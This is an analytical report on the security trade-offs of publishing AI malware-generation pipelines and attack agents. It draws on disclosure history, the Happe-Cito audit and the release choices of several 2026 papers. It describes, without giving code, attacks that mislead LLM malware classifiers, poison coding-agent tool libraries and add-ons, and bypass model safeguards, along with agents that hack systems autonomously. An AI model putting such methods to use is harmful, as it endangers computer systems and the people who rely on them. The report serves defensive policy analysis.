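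Meserole was more worried about models that developers train on the outputs of a stronger model without its owner's permission. The new model can gain the stronger one's abilities without its safeguards, and anyone can misuse it if its developer releases it openly. He also called for tests based on realistic attacks and for more uplift studies. The Forum's members are large AI companies, which have an interest in presenting AI as part of the solution, but better tests would help check their claims too.

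The NCSC's assessments have become more specific about malware. In 2025, the NCSC said attackers were almost certainly already using AI for "basic malware generation", among other things. *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) extends the NCSC's projections to 2028. In its 2026 annual review, the agency calls it "highly likely" that by 2028 someone will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means a probability of about 80% to 90%.

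A single attack would make the forecast true, even if the victim quickly contained it. The forecast may also be hard to check, since "AI-powered" can mean several things and AI-written malware often leaves no trace of its origin. Defenders may find the more general judgement in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) more useful. The agency does not expect AI to change what attackers want, but considers it highly likely that they will work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale.

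Evidence that more attacks are succeeding has lagged behind these warnings. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and classified 80 as nationally significant, according to The IT Nerd's *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028* (2026). These figures do not separate attacks that used AI from the rest. Martin reports that in early November, experts had still not seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

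Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin, organisations in several sectors had reported attacks with agent frameworks. The agency said these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of them. It also described the frameworks as noisy, meaning that defenders can easily detect them. This makes the attacks easier to stop and to count, so some of the rise may come from AI-assisted attacks having become more visible. If future frameworks are stealthier, as the agency thinks possible, reported attacks could fall while the real number rises.

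## Does publishing a malware-generation pipeline help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a complete generation pipeline probably helps attackers more than defenders, mainly because no software update can stop what it produces. Publishing the results without the working parts is easier to justify, because it warns defenders but leaves attackers with most of the work. Nobody has measured either effect, so this judgement rests on arguments about who could use the material, one well-documented false alarm, and a growing number of attacks using agent software anyone can download.

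### Full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

People who find flaws in software have disagreed for decades about whom to tell. Supporters of full disclosure publish the flaw, sometimes with a tool that exploits it, so that the maker has to act and users know they are at risk. Under coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and publishes afterwards. Happe and colleagues write that practitioners have argued for full disclosure, while software makers and computer emergency response teams prefer coordination.

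Researchers who publish to force a fix and those who wait for a fix before publishing both assume that somebody can make one.

In 2013, the member governments of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, tried to control attack software by adding intrusion software to their export control list. Researchers and large vendors objected that the controls would hinder routine work, such as reporting flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt the original wording, and the members later narrowed it. Many researchers have distrusted restrictions since. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a blog post against restricting attack tools, treats the Wassenaar dispute as part of the same argument over restrictions.

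### The quarrel over attack tools

Offensive security tools are programs for breaking into or controlling computers, which their makers usually intend for authorised testing. Many do not depend on any single flaw, so they keep working after vendors have fixed the known flaws. The dispute over releasing them intensified in 2019, when Andrew Thompson of the security firm Mandiant wrote that unrestricted release had "no viable justification". In a passage that the security writer Miessler quotes, Thompson accepts that the tools serve security and objects only to putting them on the public internet.

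The case against release is mostly that it saves attackers money. An attacker who has to build tools must pay skilled people, and loses part of that investment whenever defenders learn to recognise one. *Advanced Pasta Threat* (Litvak, 2020) summarises the complaint that free release "misses opportunities to exact development costs from threat actors". *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (scriptjunkie, 2019), a map of the arguments, adds that public tools are "free and deniable". An attacker can discard them without losing anything, and investigators learn little from finding a program that anyone could have downloaded. Richard Bejtlich, a veteran of intrusion investigations, predicted in TechRadar's *Security community tools help intruders* that attackers would keep using such tools against targets worldwide.

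The case for release is that defenders cannot prepare for methods they have never seen. SpecterOps, a company that tests its clients' defences by attacking them, usually publishes its tools as soon as they are finished. Its *A Push Toward Transparency* (2018) gives the aim as helping "the industry detect and mitigate working tradecraft", and makes an exception for software flaws that the vendor has not yet fixed. The company has held to this view since AI agents arrived. Frank (2026), in *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, writes that people build better defences when they can examine and reproduce attackers' methods.

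Some defenders also support publishing offensive tools. Hartong (2020), in *Offensive Security Tooling is Great, Here is a Defender Telling You Why*, studied the public tools that attackers used most and released detection rules that any organisation could apply. Scriptjunkie's map also lists a benefit to people without money or connections, who can learn from shared code and prove their skill by publishing their own. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* defends such tools as a check on companies that call their products secure.

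A post that Miessler quotes answers the cost argument most directly. It predicts that state groups without a public tool will "create something unknown for themselves". Defenders may prefer to face a tool they have already studied.

Litvak complained in 2020 that there was very little evidence for either side, so he compiled data on 129 open-source attack tools and searched malware samples and security reports for signs of them, according to Information Security Buzz (2020). He found that users ranged from low-level gangs to state groups. This shows that attackers adopt public tools, but not how much harm the tools cause. A public tool may save a few weeks for a state group with its own programmers, or it may give a small gang an ability it could never have built. Litvak's data also helped defenders, because he could write detection rules for the public code that attackers had copied into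 their malware.

A 2017 dispute concerned Meatpistol, a malware generator that used no language model. Two members of Salesforce's internal attack team had built it, and it cut the time needed to produce new malware from days to seconds, according to a teaching case from Santa Clara University. They planned to publish the code after a conference talk so that other researchers could improve it. Shortly before the talk, a Salesforce executive told them not to release the code, and then told them to cancel the talk, but they gave it anyway.

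### What each side gains from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a more careful way to weigh publication decisions. It compares how much a publication helps attackers cause harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it.

How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by working it out or getting it from other attackers. It also depends on whether they can use what researchers publish. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money, equipment or further expertise.

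Shevlane and Dafoe reject an argument researchers often make for publishing, that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every group acts on this prediction, they all publish and make it true. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask instead what decision they would like the whole field to adopt.

Publication helps attackers of middling ability most, because the least capable cannot use the knowledge and the most capable can discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the "Goldilocks zone", and its width depends on what researchers release.

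Suppose 1,000 people want a malware-generation pipeline. Fifty could design one unaided, another 150 could rebuild one from a detailed paper, and 400 more could only run finished code. The remaining 400 could not get even the finished code to work. Publishing a paper without code would give a pipeline to 150 people who would otherwise lack one, and publishing the code too would give one to 550. Withholding the code would therefore keep the pipeline from 400 of those 550 people, or almost three quarters.

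These numbers are invented, and better coding models change them. They let more people rebuild a program from a paper's description, so withholding the code protects less than it used to. But publishing the paper also makes less difference, because more people can write a similar program without reading it.

For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe again consider who would have known anyway, since another warning achieves little if defenders are already aware of the danger. They also consider how many people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it. For example, a company can change its own website in an afternoon, but replacing the locks in every office building would take years.

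The method covers only deliberate misuse and its prevention. It leaves out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so a publication could be bad for security and still be worthwhile.

### Why the rules for software flaws may not fit

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version for fear of misuse and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term borrowed from computer security. Two students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often delay publication for only about a month, whereas OpenAI's delay lasted several months.

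Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure usually works well for software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the same flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers less protection.

Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme example, because knowing how to enrich uranium does not help anyone build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn AI researchers not to assume that openness favours defence in their field just because it does for software flaws. They tentatively conclude that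 publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant share of cases.

Their main reason applies only partly to malware. They were thinking of uses such as phone calls with a cloned voice, which exploit people's habit of trusting familiar voices, a habit no software patch can fix. Malware attacks computers, and Shevlane and Dafoe consider digital systems the easiest kind to repair on a large scale. Their conclusion about AI research in general therefore does not settle the question for malware.

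Life scientists' procedures for reviewing research that others could turn into weapons don't fully suit security research either. Happe and colleagues think reviewers could assess dangerous security research in a similar way. But they note that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits who can misuse a paper, while a language model costs very little to run.

### No vendor to notify and no patch to wait for

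A researcher who finds a flaw in a web browser knows whom to contact, but it is much less clear whom the maker of a malware-generation pipeline should contact. The developer of the underlying model can strengthen the model's safeguards if it runs the model itself, but it cannot change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Security firms can add detections for the samples in the study, but the pipeline can produce other samples. Warning the developer and security firms helps somewhat, but it does not establish a date after which publication is safe.

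Some studies identify weaknesses that a vendor can repair. The BypassGym researchers tested their agents against six products, so six vendors could use such findings. A repair would benefit those vendors' customers, but the agents could still look for another weakness, and they might find one sooner with a stronger model.

For most malware, the closest equivalent to a patch is better detection. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that publishing an attack can help people build detectors, but they warn that attackers can adapt to a detector. They cite an experiment with Grover, a model that researchers built to generate fake news. Once a detector had removed the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the researchers trained the detector on many of the new articles. Unlike fake news, malware has to do something harmful on the victim's computer, so behavioural detection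 can limit how far attackers adapt. Publication is therefore less dangerous if detectors respond to behaviour that the pipeline cannot change.

Litvak's way of turning public tools against their users also works less well for generation pipelines. A traditional attack tool often ends up on the victim's computer, where defenders can recognise its code. A pipeline stays on the attacker's computer and only its output reaches the victim, so a defender who has studied the published version may know roughly what to expect but have no particular code to search for.

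Large security firms are the defenders best able to use a published pipeline, but they need it least because they have the skilled staff, access to models and enormous malware collections to build their own. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about Facebook, which employed many AI researchers and did not depend on outsiders to discover how people might misuse its platform. University groups and small security companies would gain more from publication. A hospital with two technicians could not use a pipeline, and would benefit only after somebody else had turned the research into a product.

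A moderately skilled criminal, by contrast, only needs to get the code running. This difference is the main reason to expect a complete pipeline to help attackers more than defenders. The argument is weaker if the pipeline is hard to run, or if existing behavioural detection reliably stops the malware it produces.

### When a released tool gets stronger

Happe and colleagues argue that agents for breaking into computers are unpredictable in three ways that earlier attack tools were not. The model decides what to do, so an agent may behave differently from one run to the next. Its impact cannot be predicted because it pursues a general goal instead of exploiting one known flaw. Its makers also cannot predict who will use it, because it takes much less training to use than older tools.

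Earlier tools had one of these properties but not all three. Programs that feed random data into software to make it crash find unpredictable faults, but they only list those faults, and the programs take expertise to use well. Scanning a power station's control systems can have unpredictable effects, but few people can get access to them. Happe and colleagues think that limits on two of the properties used to compensate for the lack of a limit on the third. An agent has all three properties without those limits.

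Coordinated disclosure is almost impossible for an agent that finds flaws by itself. Its developers don't know which systems it will attack or which flaws it will find, so they have nobody in particular to warn. If a tool exploits only one flaw, its developers can delay publication until the vendor has fixed it.

The agent can also improve after its release without more work by its author. Most such tools consist of a model and ordinary software that connects it to other programs, and users can replace the model. When newer models appeared around November 2025, the success rate of one published research agent rose by a factor of 16 to 25. An increase of that size would raise a 2% success rate at release to between 32% and 50%.

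Happe and colleagues consider it much less convincing now to justify releasing a prototype, as researchers often do, by saying that it is too weak for real attacks. That may be true on publication day and false a year later, and the author can't fix the problem afterwards because people will have made copies. Happe and colleagues think it would be unfair to blame a careful author if a stronger model later got around the prototype's safeguards in a way nobody could have foreseen. But authors who publish today have seen this happen, so they can no longer say it was unforeseeable.

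A good reply is that most of the improvement comes from the new model. Suppose an older model succeeds in 1% of attempts alone and 10% with the published software, while a newer one succeeds in 60% alone and 70% with it. The published agent has become seven times as successful, but the software's own contribution has only risen from nine percentage points to ten. In the repeat of RAND's trial, Claude Code solved every challenge from simple instructions, so specialised software could have added little. Happe and colleagues recommend that authors test their tools with at least two models, to separate the tool's contribution from the model's. That comparison would help show whether releasing the tool matters.

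Their argument is based on ethical reasoning, not measured harm, and it concerns agents that break into systems. A pipeline that only rewrites one type of program has a more predictable impact than an agent that can choose its targets freely. But its user can still replace the model, and just as wide a range of people could use it. Happe and colleagues expect attackers to gain more in the short term, although in the long run the same technology might give many more organisations access to security testing.

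### What researchers say in favour of release

The most scientific reason for publishing everything is that others can then reproduce the results. If researchers report that a pipeline succeeded in most attempts, nobody can tell from the paper alone whether they chose an unusually easy test. Elastic's *Why we release our security research*, written in 2019 by staff of the security company Endgame, notes how easily a researcher can present a cherry-picked result, and recommends open code as a remedy. Exaggerated results in malware studies cause needless alarm and misdirect spending. But science only requires that somebody other than the original researchers can repeat the work, so a few independent experts could check a result in private, without the code being released to everybody.

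The Endgame researchers had released material that attackers could misuse, including software for testing whether altered malware could get past machine-learning detectors. They published defences with each attack method and targeted a stand-in for commercial products rather than a copy of one. They also judged that attackers already had easier ways to avoid detection. But they did not think researchers should release everything. They worried about models that deceive people, because nobody can patch human perception, and suggested independent review for research that its authors consider dangerous. Their reasoning would support caution about publishing a malware pipeline, to the extent that defenders cannot patch against it either.

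Training defenders is another reason to publish. Hartong could write detection rules because he could run the tools himself, and attack teams use such tools to convince managers that a danger is real. Much of this benefit comes from seeing what malware does when it runs, which defenders can also learn from shared samples and behavioural records. A generator also lets them test whether their software would detect versions that nobody has seen yet. That is valuable, but only to the fairly small number of organisations able to run such tests.

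The claim that attackers already know what a paper would teach them is convincing for general ideas. Criminals did not need a paper to learn that a coding model can write malware. The claim is less convincing for finished software, because an attacker can know that a tool is possible without having one that works. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against considering only the most capable attackers. A state agency may have built its own pipeline years ago, but many small-time criminals have not.

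The claim that every attacker already knows the idea also weakens the case for publishing. If it is that obvious, security firms probably know it too, and a paper warning them about it would add nothing new. Publication does the most good when attackers know something that defenders do not.

### PromptLock, the prototype that ESET took for a discovery

PromptLock is a useful test of these arguments. ESET announced it in August 2025 as the first AI-powered ransomware, but it was a New York University prototype. On 3 September, ESET (2025) added a note to its page saying that the researchers behind an academic study had contacted it and that their prototype "closely resembles" the PromptLock samples.

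ESET judged from the start that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept or unfinished, but it didn't know who had written it. Some accounts exaggerate its mistake. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reports that the firm took the files for working ransomware made by criminals, and Raz told iTnews that the false alarm proved such systems could deceive security experts.

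Raz and colleagues write that they did not intend to give attackers "actionable tools", and they withheld many of the working materials. Another member of the team, Meet Udeshi, told Washington Square News (2025) that the purpose of the work was "to alert the community of this new class of threats".

Attackers were already using malware that calls a language model before the NYU team began its research. Russian military hackers used PromptSteal in June 2025, and the team started in late July, according to Washington Square News. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* presents Google's later findings as confirmation that attackers were now creating malware similar to the team's prototype. The prototype extended the idea to a whole ransomware attack, but later malware that resembles it is not necessarily a copy.

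No major antivirus product detected the file when the team uploaded it, Raz told CyberScoop. ESET then published fingerprints for seven files so that other firms could recognise them. Those fingerprints would not identify a new program built on the same idea, but the study also described behaviour that defenders could monitor. OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classifies the case as a hazard because the program had not hurt anyone.

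The team could have avoided the confusion. According to iTnews, it had uploaded the prototype without clearly marking it as academic. A label in the file and a message to security firms would have given defenders the same technical warning without the false alarm, though the warning might have attracted less attention. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" and told CyberScoop that coverage had spread because people thought the program was "in the wild". Publicity that depends on a misunderstanding is a poor argument for publication, and repeated false alarms could lead defenders to ignore a real one.

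The PromptLock case supports publishing a warning when attackers already have the basic idea and the researchers withhold the working parts. The team chose not to publish a complete pipeline, so the case doesn't support doing that.

### Do attackers use publicly released agents?

In early 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team found that an unknown attacker had used commercial AI services while breaking into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries, The Hacker News (2026) reports. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the internet traffic monitoring firm Team Cymru, then linked the case to CyberStrikeAI, an open-source AI platform for security testing. The firm found servers running the platform at 21 addresses between 20 January and 26 February. One of them had communicated with the hacked firewalls, according to SC Media's *Novel CyberStrikeAI tool exploited in attacks*.

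In Beauceron Security's *AI-powered attack kits go open source* (2026), Canadian security executive David Shipley called the platform's open release "irresponsible" and compared the change from older tools to going "from muskets to AK-47s". The evidence at that point supported a more modest claim. Some of the 21 addresses may have belonged to legitimate testers, and one connection does not show that the platform carried out the break-ins, since the attacker could have used it for something else. But Team Cymru would have missed any copy whose traffic it couldn't see or recognise.

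Later cases show more clearly that attackers use published tools. Unit 42 obtained an attacker's own session logs and configuration files, which show that a public agent framework, working with a DeepSeek model, did most of the attacking. The agent looked for weaknesses, downloaded attack code that other people had published and tried it on the targets. The attacker therefore benefited from the publication of both the agent and the attack code. According to Happe and colleagues, somebody used an open-source agent in July 2026 to hack Thailand's finance ministry autonomously.

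In August the Taiwanese government confirmed an attack on one of its portals. The attacker had combined two open-source agent projects and added custom software to coordinate up to eight agents at once, according to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*. The agents found 21 connected systems behind the portal. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who ran an open-source security-testing platform against companies' live websites, with nobody supervising the agents.

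It is therefore well established that attackers reuse public agents. It is unknown how many of these attacks would have failed without the agents, as it was for the older tools that Litvak studied. Some of the attackers were clearly able to adapt what they downloaded, which places them near the upper end of the Goldilocks zone. They might have built something similar themselves, though probably later.

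Some attackers used platforms designed for security testing, whose developers could have foreseen this kind of misuse. The two projects used in the Taiwan attack, however, are general-purpose agents that people also use for office work and programming. Rules about publishing attack research would not have covered these agents, and restricting them would affect many harmless users.

None of these reports describes an attacker using a malware-generation pipeline from an academic paper. Attackers may have had little use for one when capable agents were freely available, or researchers may have released too little for anyone to reuse. Attackers may also have used one without anyone noticing, because a pipeline runs on the attacker's own computer, and investigators seldom get to see the attacker's side as Unit 42 did.

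## What do researchers release or withhold, and what do their venues require?

In an audit of papers on AI attack agents, half had released code or prompts that attackers could use, and few described any concrete step to limit misuse. Recent papers on malicious code tend to be more careful. Most withhold finished malware, though some release the means of making more. The main security conferences now have ethics rules, but these mostly require authors to discuss harm. The law leaves most publication decisions to researchers.

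### An audit of 54 papers on attack agents

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present an AI agent for breaking into computers. They excluded benchmarks and programs that only generate exploits or malicious payloads, so the audit does not cover studies such as BypassGym. Its results come from a field closely related to malware research. Both fields produce tools that anyone can aim at a new target and that become more capable when someone connects a better model.

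On 8 June 2026 the two researchers searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 papers it returned. Scopus misses many preprints, papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review, so the pair also checked 186 later works that cited two influential early papers, and kept another 19.

Happe scored each paper on eleven points, such as whether it discussed misuse, released code or advised defenders, and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models then scored the papers by the same written rules, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement. One of the two influential early papers was their own, so they were also judging their own past practice.

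Of the 54 papers, 57% recognised that someone could misuse the agent, but only 15% (eight papers) reported a concrete countermeasure. Four restricted access to the agent, four gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers, and in one the researchers told a software maker about a new flaw (one paper did two of these). The share rises to 33% if generic advice counts too, such as telling companies to harden their systems. Papers that recognised the risk of misuse were more likely to offer defenders at least generic advice (52%, compared with 9% of the others).

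By contrast, 91% of the papers described measures that protected the experiment, such as isolating the test machines or having a person approve commands. These measures keep an agent from accidentally damaging the wrong system, but they don't stop a criminal from downloading the agent and running it elsewhere.

Twenty-one papers (39%) released the agent's code, and six more (11%) printed attack prompts without releasing all the code. Four (7%) withheld the agent or restricted access to it, citing security reasons. The other 23 (43%) did not mention release.

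Those 23 papers make the results hard to interpret. Some of the researchers may have kept their code private because it was dangerous, and others because it was unfinished or because nobody had asked for it. On the most generous reading Happe and Cito tried, which counts every unreleased agent and even generic advice as a precaution, 70% of the papers had a countermeasure. The true share could therefore be anywhere between 15% and 70%, depending on what counts as a countermeasure and on why the researchers withheld their code, which many of them never stated.

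Researchers who recognised the potential for misuse were not more likely to withhold code or prompts. Among papers that released them, 70% recognised this potential, compared with 44% of the rest. Perhaps deciding to publish an agent prompted some researchers to write about its dangers. Only two papers mentioned that better models would make a published agent more useful to attackers, although this has already happened to at least one.

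Nine papers (17%) reported getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the model's developer. A private report would have taken little effort and might have let the developer strengthen the safeguards before publication.

Peer review does not seem to have made papers much more likely to discuss ethics. Preprints did so about one and a half times as often as peer-reviewed papers, though with so few papers the difference could be due to chance. Most of the 54 papers appeared before the main conferences introduced their 2026 rules, so the audit mostly shows what researchers did under looser requirements.

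### What the conferences require

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers accept or reject complete papers. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. All six reserve the right to reject a paper that does not comply, but their requirements differ widely. In the table, "sometimes" means the requirement depends on the paper or the conference only encourages it.

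| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Steps to reduce harm | Discussion of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Always | Always | Always | Sometimes |
| IEEE S&P | Always | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| IEEE EuroS&P | No | Always | No | No |
| ACM CCS | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| NDSS | Sometimes | Always | Sometimes | No |
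| ACM AsiaCCS | No | No | No | No |

USENIX Security has the most demanding rules. Authors must identify everyone their work affects, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe how they reduced the harms or, if they did not, list the risks that remain. CCS refers authors to the USENIX rules when a paper raises ethical questions. NDSS requires authors to consider the consequences of both conducting and publishing the research. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS give authors only a sentence or two of guidance.

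Four of the six conferences (all but EuroS&P and AsiaCCS) refer directly or indirectly to the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in research on information and communication technology. It has four principles:

- beneficence, which means doing good and limiting harm;
- respect for persons, which includes getting their consent;
- justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits;
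- respect for law and the public interest.

These principles fit some kinds of research better than others. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied each one to their study of a defence for coding agents. Under respect for persons, they noted that the study had no human participants. Under justice, they noted testing models from six developers so that no single company bore the burden of the evaluation. Neither point has much to do with whether a criminal could use the results. For a malware study, most of the difficulty falls under beneficence, which doesn't tell researchers how to compare a benefit to defenders with a benefit to attackers.

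Researchers can apply the same principles and make different decisions. Wu and colleagues withheld the malware that models produced in their tests. Pianese and colleagues, who studied AI-written PowerShell malware, also followed the Menlo Report, but they concluded that preparing defenders outweighed the "marginal risk" of helping attackers and shared a dataset of real malware.

### Will the rules lead to more precautions?

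Happe and Cito doubt it. A team that builds an attack agent from known methods and tests it in an isolated laboratory without human participants usually needs no approval from an ethics board, and it has no new flaw to report. It only has to discuss who might be harmed, and the audit shows that many researchers already do this without reducing the harm. Even under the USENIX rules, a team can comply by listing a risk and leaving it unmitigated. Happe and Cito think conferences would have to ask explicitly about release decisions and help for defenders.

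This prediction is plausible, but some newer papers are encouraging. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, followed the 2026 USENIX guidelines in a study of malicious add-ons for coding agents. They discussed the possible harms, what they had done about each one, and which material they were restricting. A few careful papers can't settle the question, because these researchers might have taken the same precautions without the rules. Repeating the audit with papers submitted under the new rules would be a better test.

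The conferences also press researchers to release more. USENIX Security has an open science policy as well as its ethics rules, and Liu and colleagues cite the open science policy as their reason for releasing their materials. An author therefore has to convince reviewers both that others can check the work and that criminals can't easily use it. Happe and Cito acknowledge this conflict but do not resolve it.

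They offer authors a checklist, which in brief asks them to:

- write a separate ethics section that identifies the groups affected and weighs the benefits and harms to each;
- explain why they continued the research and published it;
- reduce the harms, both in the laboratory and in outside use, or state which ones remain;
- describe concrete ways in which someone could misuse the work, and how better models could change the risk;
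- involve an ethics board if the work affects people or other organisations' systems, or if the agent can reach the public internet;
- report new flaws to software makers, and safeguard bypasses to model developers;
- tell defenders how to protect themselves.

The point about better models goes beyond what any of the six conferences requires, and it is the most useful addition for research on AI tools. The internet rule is also sensible, because an agent with internet access can attack an outsider by mistake. But the checklist has no separate item on what authors released and why, which is surprising because Happe and Cito scored papers on this and found that 43% did not mention it.

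### What recent papers on malicious code hold back

Seven papers from 2026 show the range of choices researchers make about what to release. They are not a representative sample, because each discusses release openly, but they allow a closer comparison of what other researchers lose and what attackers are denied under each choice.

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) released the least. The researchers tested whether malware could mislead the language models that some analysts use to sort suspicious files. The attack changed 30 of one model's 35 correct verdicts to "benign". They described the attack in general terms and published their measurements, but withheld the attack code, the samples and the program for making them. They also did not upload active samples to VirusTotal, so no security firm could find one there and mistake it for a criminal's work, as ESET did with PromptLock.

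Outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly or check whether the 35 samples were unusually easy. Developers can also change the commercial models at any time, so even the original team might not get the same result again. Attackers learn that the idea works but have to build the tool themselves. Choi and colleagues recommend that defenders give the model independently verified facts about each file, because telling it to be sceptical cut the attack's success by only about half.

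### Restricting samples and publishing the rest

Liu and colleagues kept more of their work open. They examined 98,380 add-ons for coding agents and confirmed that 157 were malicious. They published their detection scripts, labels and statistics, but people must apply for the full malicious samples. Applicants must state their institution and intended use, agree not to pass the samples on, and acknowledge whether the affected parties have been told. This is a form of gated release, which means giving material only to people who have been checked.

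Other researchers can inspect the method and run it on new add-ons without asking anyone. They need permission to study the original samples, and a hobbyist or independent programmer may have no institution to name in their request. The restricted archive is becoming more important because the websites that listed the 157 add-ons have removed them. Someone who repeated the search today would probably not find the same files.

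Attackers lose an organised collection of working examples but still have access to the methods, since other attackers were already using them and anyone could have copied the add-ons before the websites took them down. Liu and colleagues also replaced the publishers' names with codes and left out links to the files, which makes the samples harder to find and protects developers from public accusation if any labels are wrong.

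Wu, Zhao and colleagues withheld raw malware and the text they used to test their defence against attempts to bypass safeguards. They promised to release the defence, which reduced the average severity of the malware that models produced from 3.37 to 0.58 out of 10, along with the test scripts and cleaned result files. This material is enough to check their statistics. They also acknowledged that anyone with the public test collection and access to the models can regenerate the missing outputs.

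Withholding these samples therefore does little more than inconvenience attackers. It hinders other researchers slightly more than it seems to, because the severity scores came from a single language model, and nobody outside the team can check those scores without the original programs. Researchers could use new outputs to test the model's judgment in general, but not to find its mistakes in the published results. Some security firms may already have the programs, since the team also scored malware with VirusTotal.

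BypassGym, which tests whether agents' programs can run on protected computers, withholds similar things but promises to release much more. Yuan and colleagues say they will publish the framework's source code and all their experimental data after peer review. They will not release ready-to-run programs or the raw payloads, and they cannot redistribute the commercial security products. They have reported their results to all the vendors and offered to help fix the problems.

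Withholding the samples but releasing the framework would keep the finished programs from attackers. Other researchers would lose little except time and money, because they could repeat the study with their own licences and test machines. But the framework lets an agent try, get feedback and try again, which makes it much closer to a generation pipeline than any single sample is. Withholding the samples therefore protects less against someone able to set up the framework than against someone who wants a program that works today.

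### Showing the dangerous parts only to reviewers

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that save the tools they write and reuse them. When the researchers put harmful code in a shared library, agents copied it into new tools in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks, depending on the model. The public version contains harmless stand-ins for the malware, and only the paper's reviewers can see the working versions.

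The stand-ins are good enough to test the main claim, because it depends on whether the agent copies the code, not on how much damage the code does. However, other researchers can't check whether realistic malware behaves the same way. Reviewers have access to the code and could check this, but they may not have run it, and nobody else can run it after the review.

Wu and colleagues withheld the working malware, which is the part attackers can most easily get elsewhere. They deliberately published the new and more dangerous discovery of how to make an agent copy the code. They argue that defenders need to recognise the method and that attackers could easily reproduce it anyway. They also saw no reason to delay, because the weakness comes from the design of such agents and no single company could fix it. At the same time, they published a defence that reduced the rate of copying to at most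 6.7% in their tests. Their case for publication is reasonable because of this defence, not because they withheld the malware.

### Prompts and training data

Young and Moody collected 1,554 requests for malicious code from four public sources. They release their own code and labels openly but give the text of the requests only to "bona fide researchers" who apply. Before opening access, they give the maintainers of the original collections 14 days to review the release. They also promise to remove text within 30 days if one of the original authors objects.

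The restriction briefly delays researchers who can show that they qualify and shuts out those who can't. It keeps very little from attackers, because the requests were already public and contain no malware. Its main benefit may be that it makes later tests more reliable. If a collection circulates freely, its text can end up in the training data of new models, which might then learn to refuse those requests without becoming safer in general. Young and Moody, however, justify the restriction as a precaution against misuse.

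Pianese and colleagues were more open with their PowerShell dataset, which pairs 1,944 malicious scripts and commands with written descriptions. They link to it on a public hosting site and say it is available to the scientific community. In their ethics statement, they write that they carefully control the distribution of dangerous material, but they do not explain how. They also point out that all the malware came from public sources.

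That argument covers the malware, but the researchers also cleaned up the scripts and wrote descriptions so that people could train and test models on them, and this work was not public before. Other researchers lose almost nothing when it is released publicly, and defenders can use the paired scripts and descriptions to study what AI-written malware looks like. But attackers who want to adapt a small open-weight model save the work of preparing the data. Releasing the descriptions only to people who applied would have kept the study reproducible and added only a modest burden.

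Researchers withhold some material for legal reasons rather than for safety. Pianese and colleagues concealed the name of one model because of its licence, and the BypassGym team can't share commercial software. These omissions prevent readers from repeating those parts of the studies exactly, but they barely affect attackers. A release statement is more useful if it separates legal limits from security precautions, because otherwise a paper can look more cautious than it is.

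Across the seven papers, researchers most often withhold finished malware. Withholding it is easy to justify because few readers need it, but it is also the material that a coding model can most easily replace. Choi and colleagues withheld the program that makes the samples, which denied attackers more but left outsiders unable to fully check the results. Anyone judging a release decision should therefore ask what an attacker could still produce with the public material, and how much work that would take.

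### Export controls and the EU AI Act

Export controls restrict sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. They can apply to research because putting a file online lets people abroad download it. Happe and colleagues identify two sets of controls that cover intrusion software. One is the 2013 change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which members narrowed after researchers objected, and the other is the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021.

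The EU's control list covers software specially designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, which it defines partly by the ability to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. A pipeline that generates malware could therefore fall under the controls even if the individual programs it produces do not.

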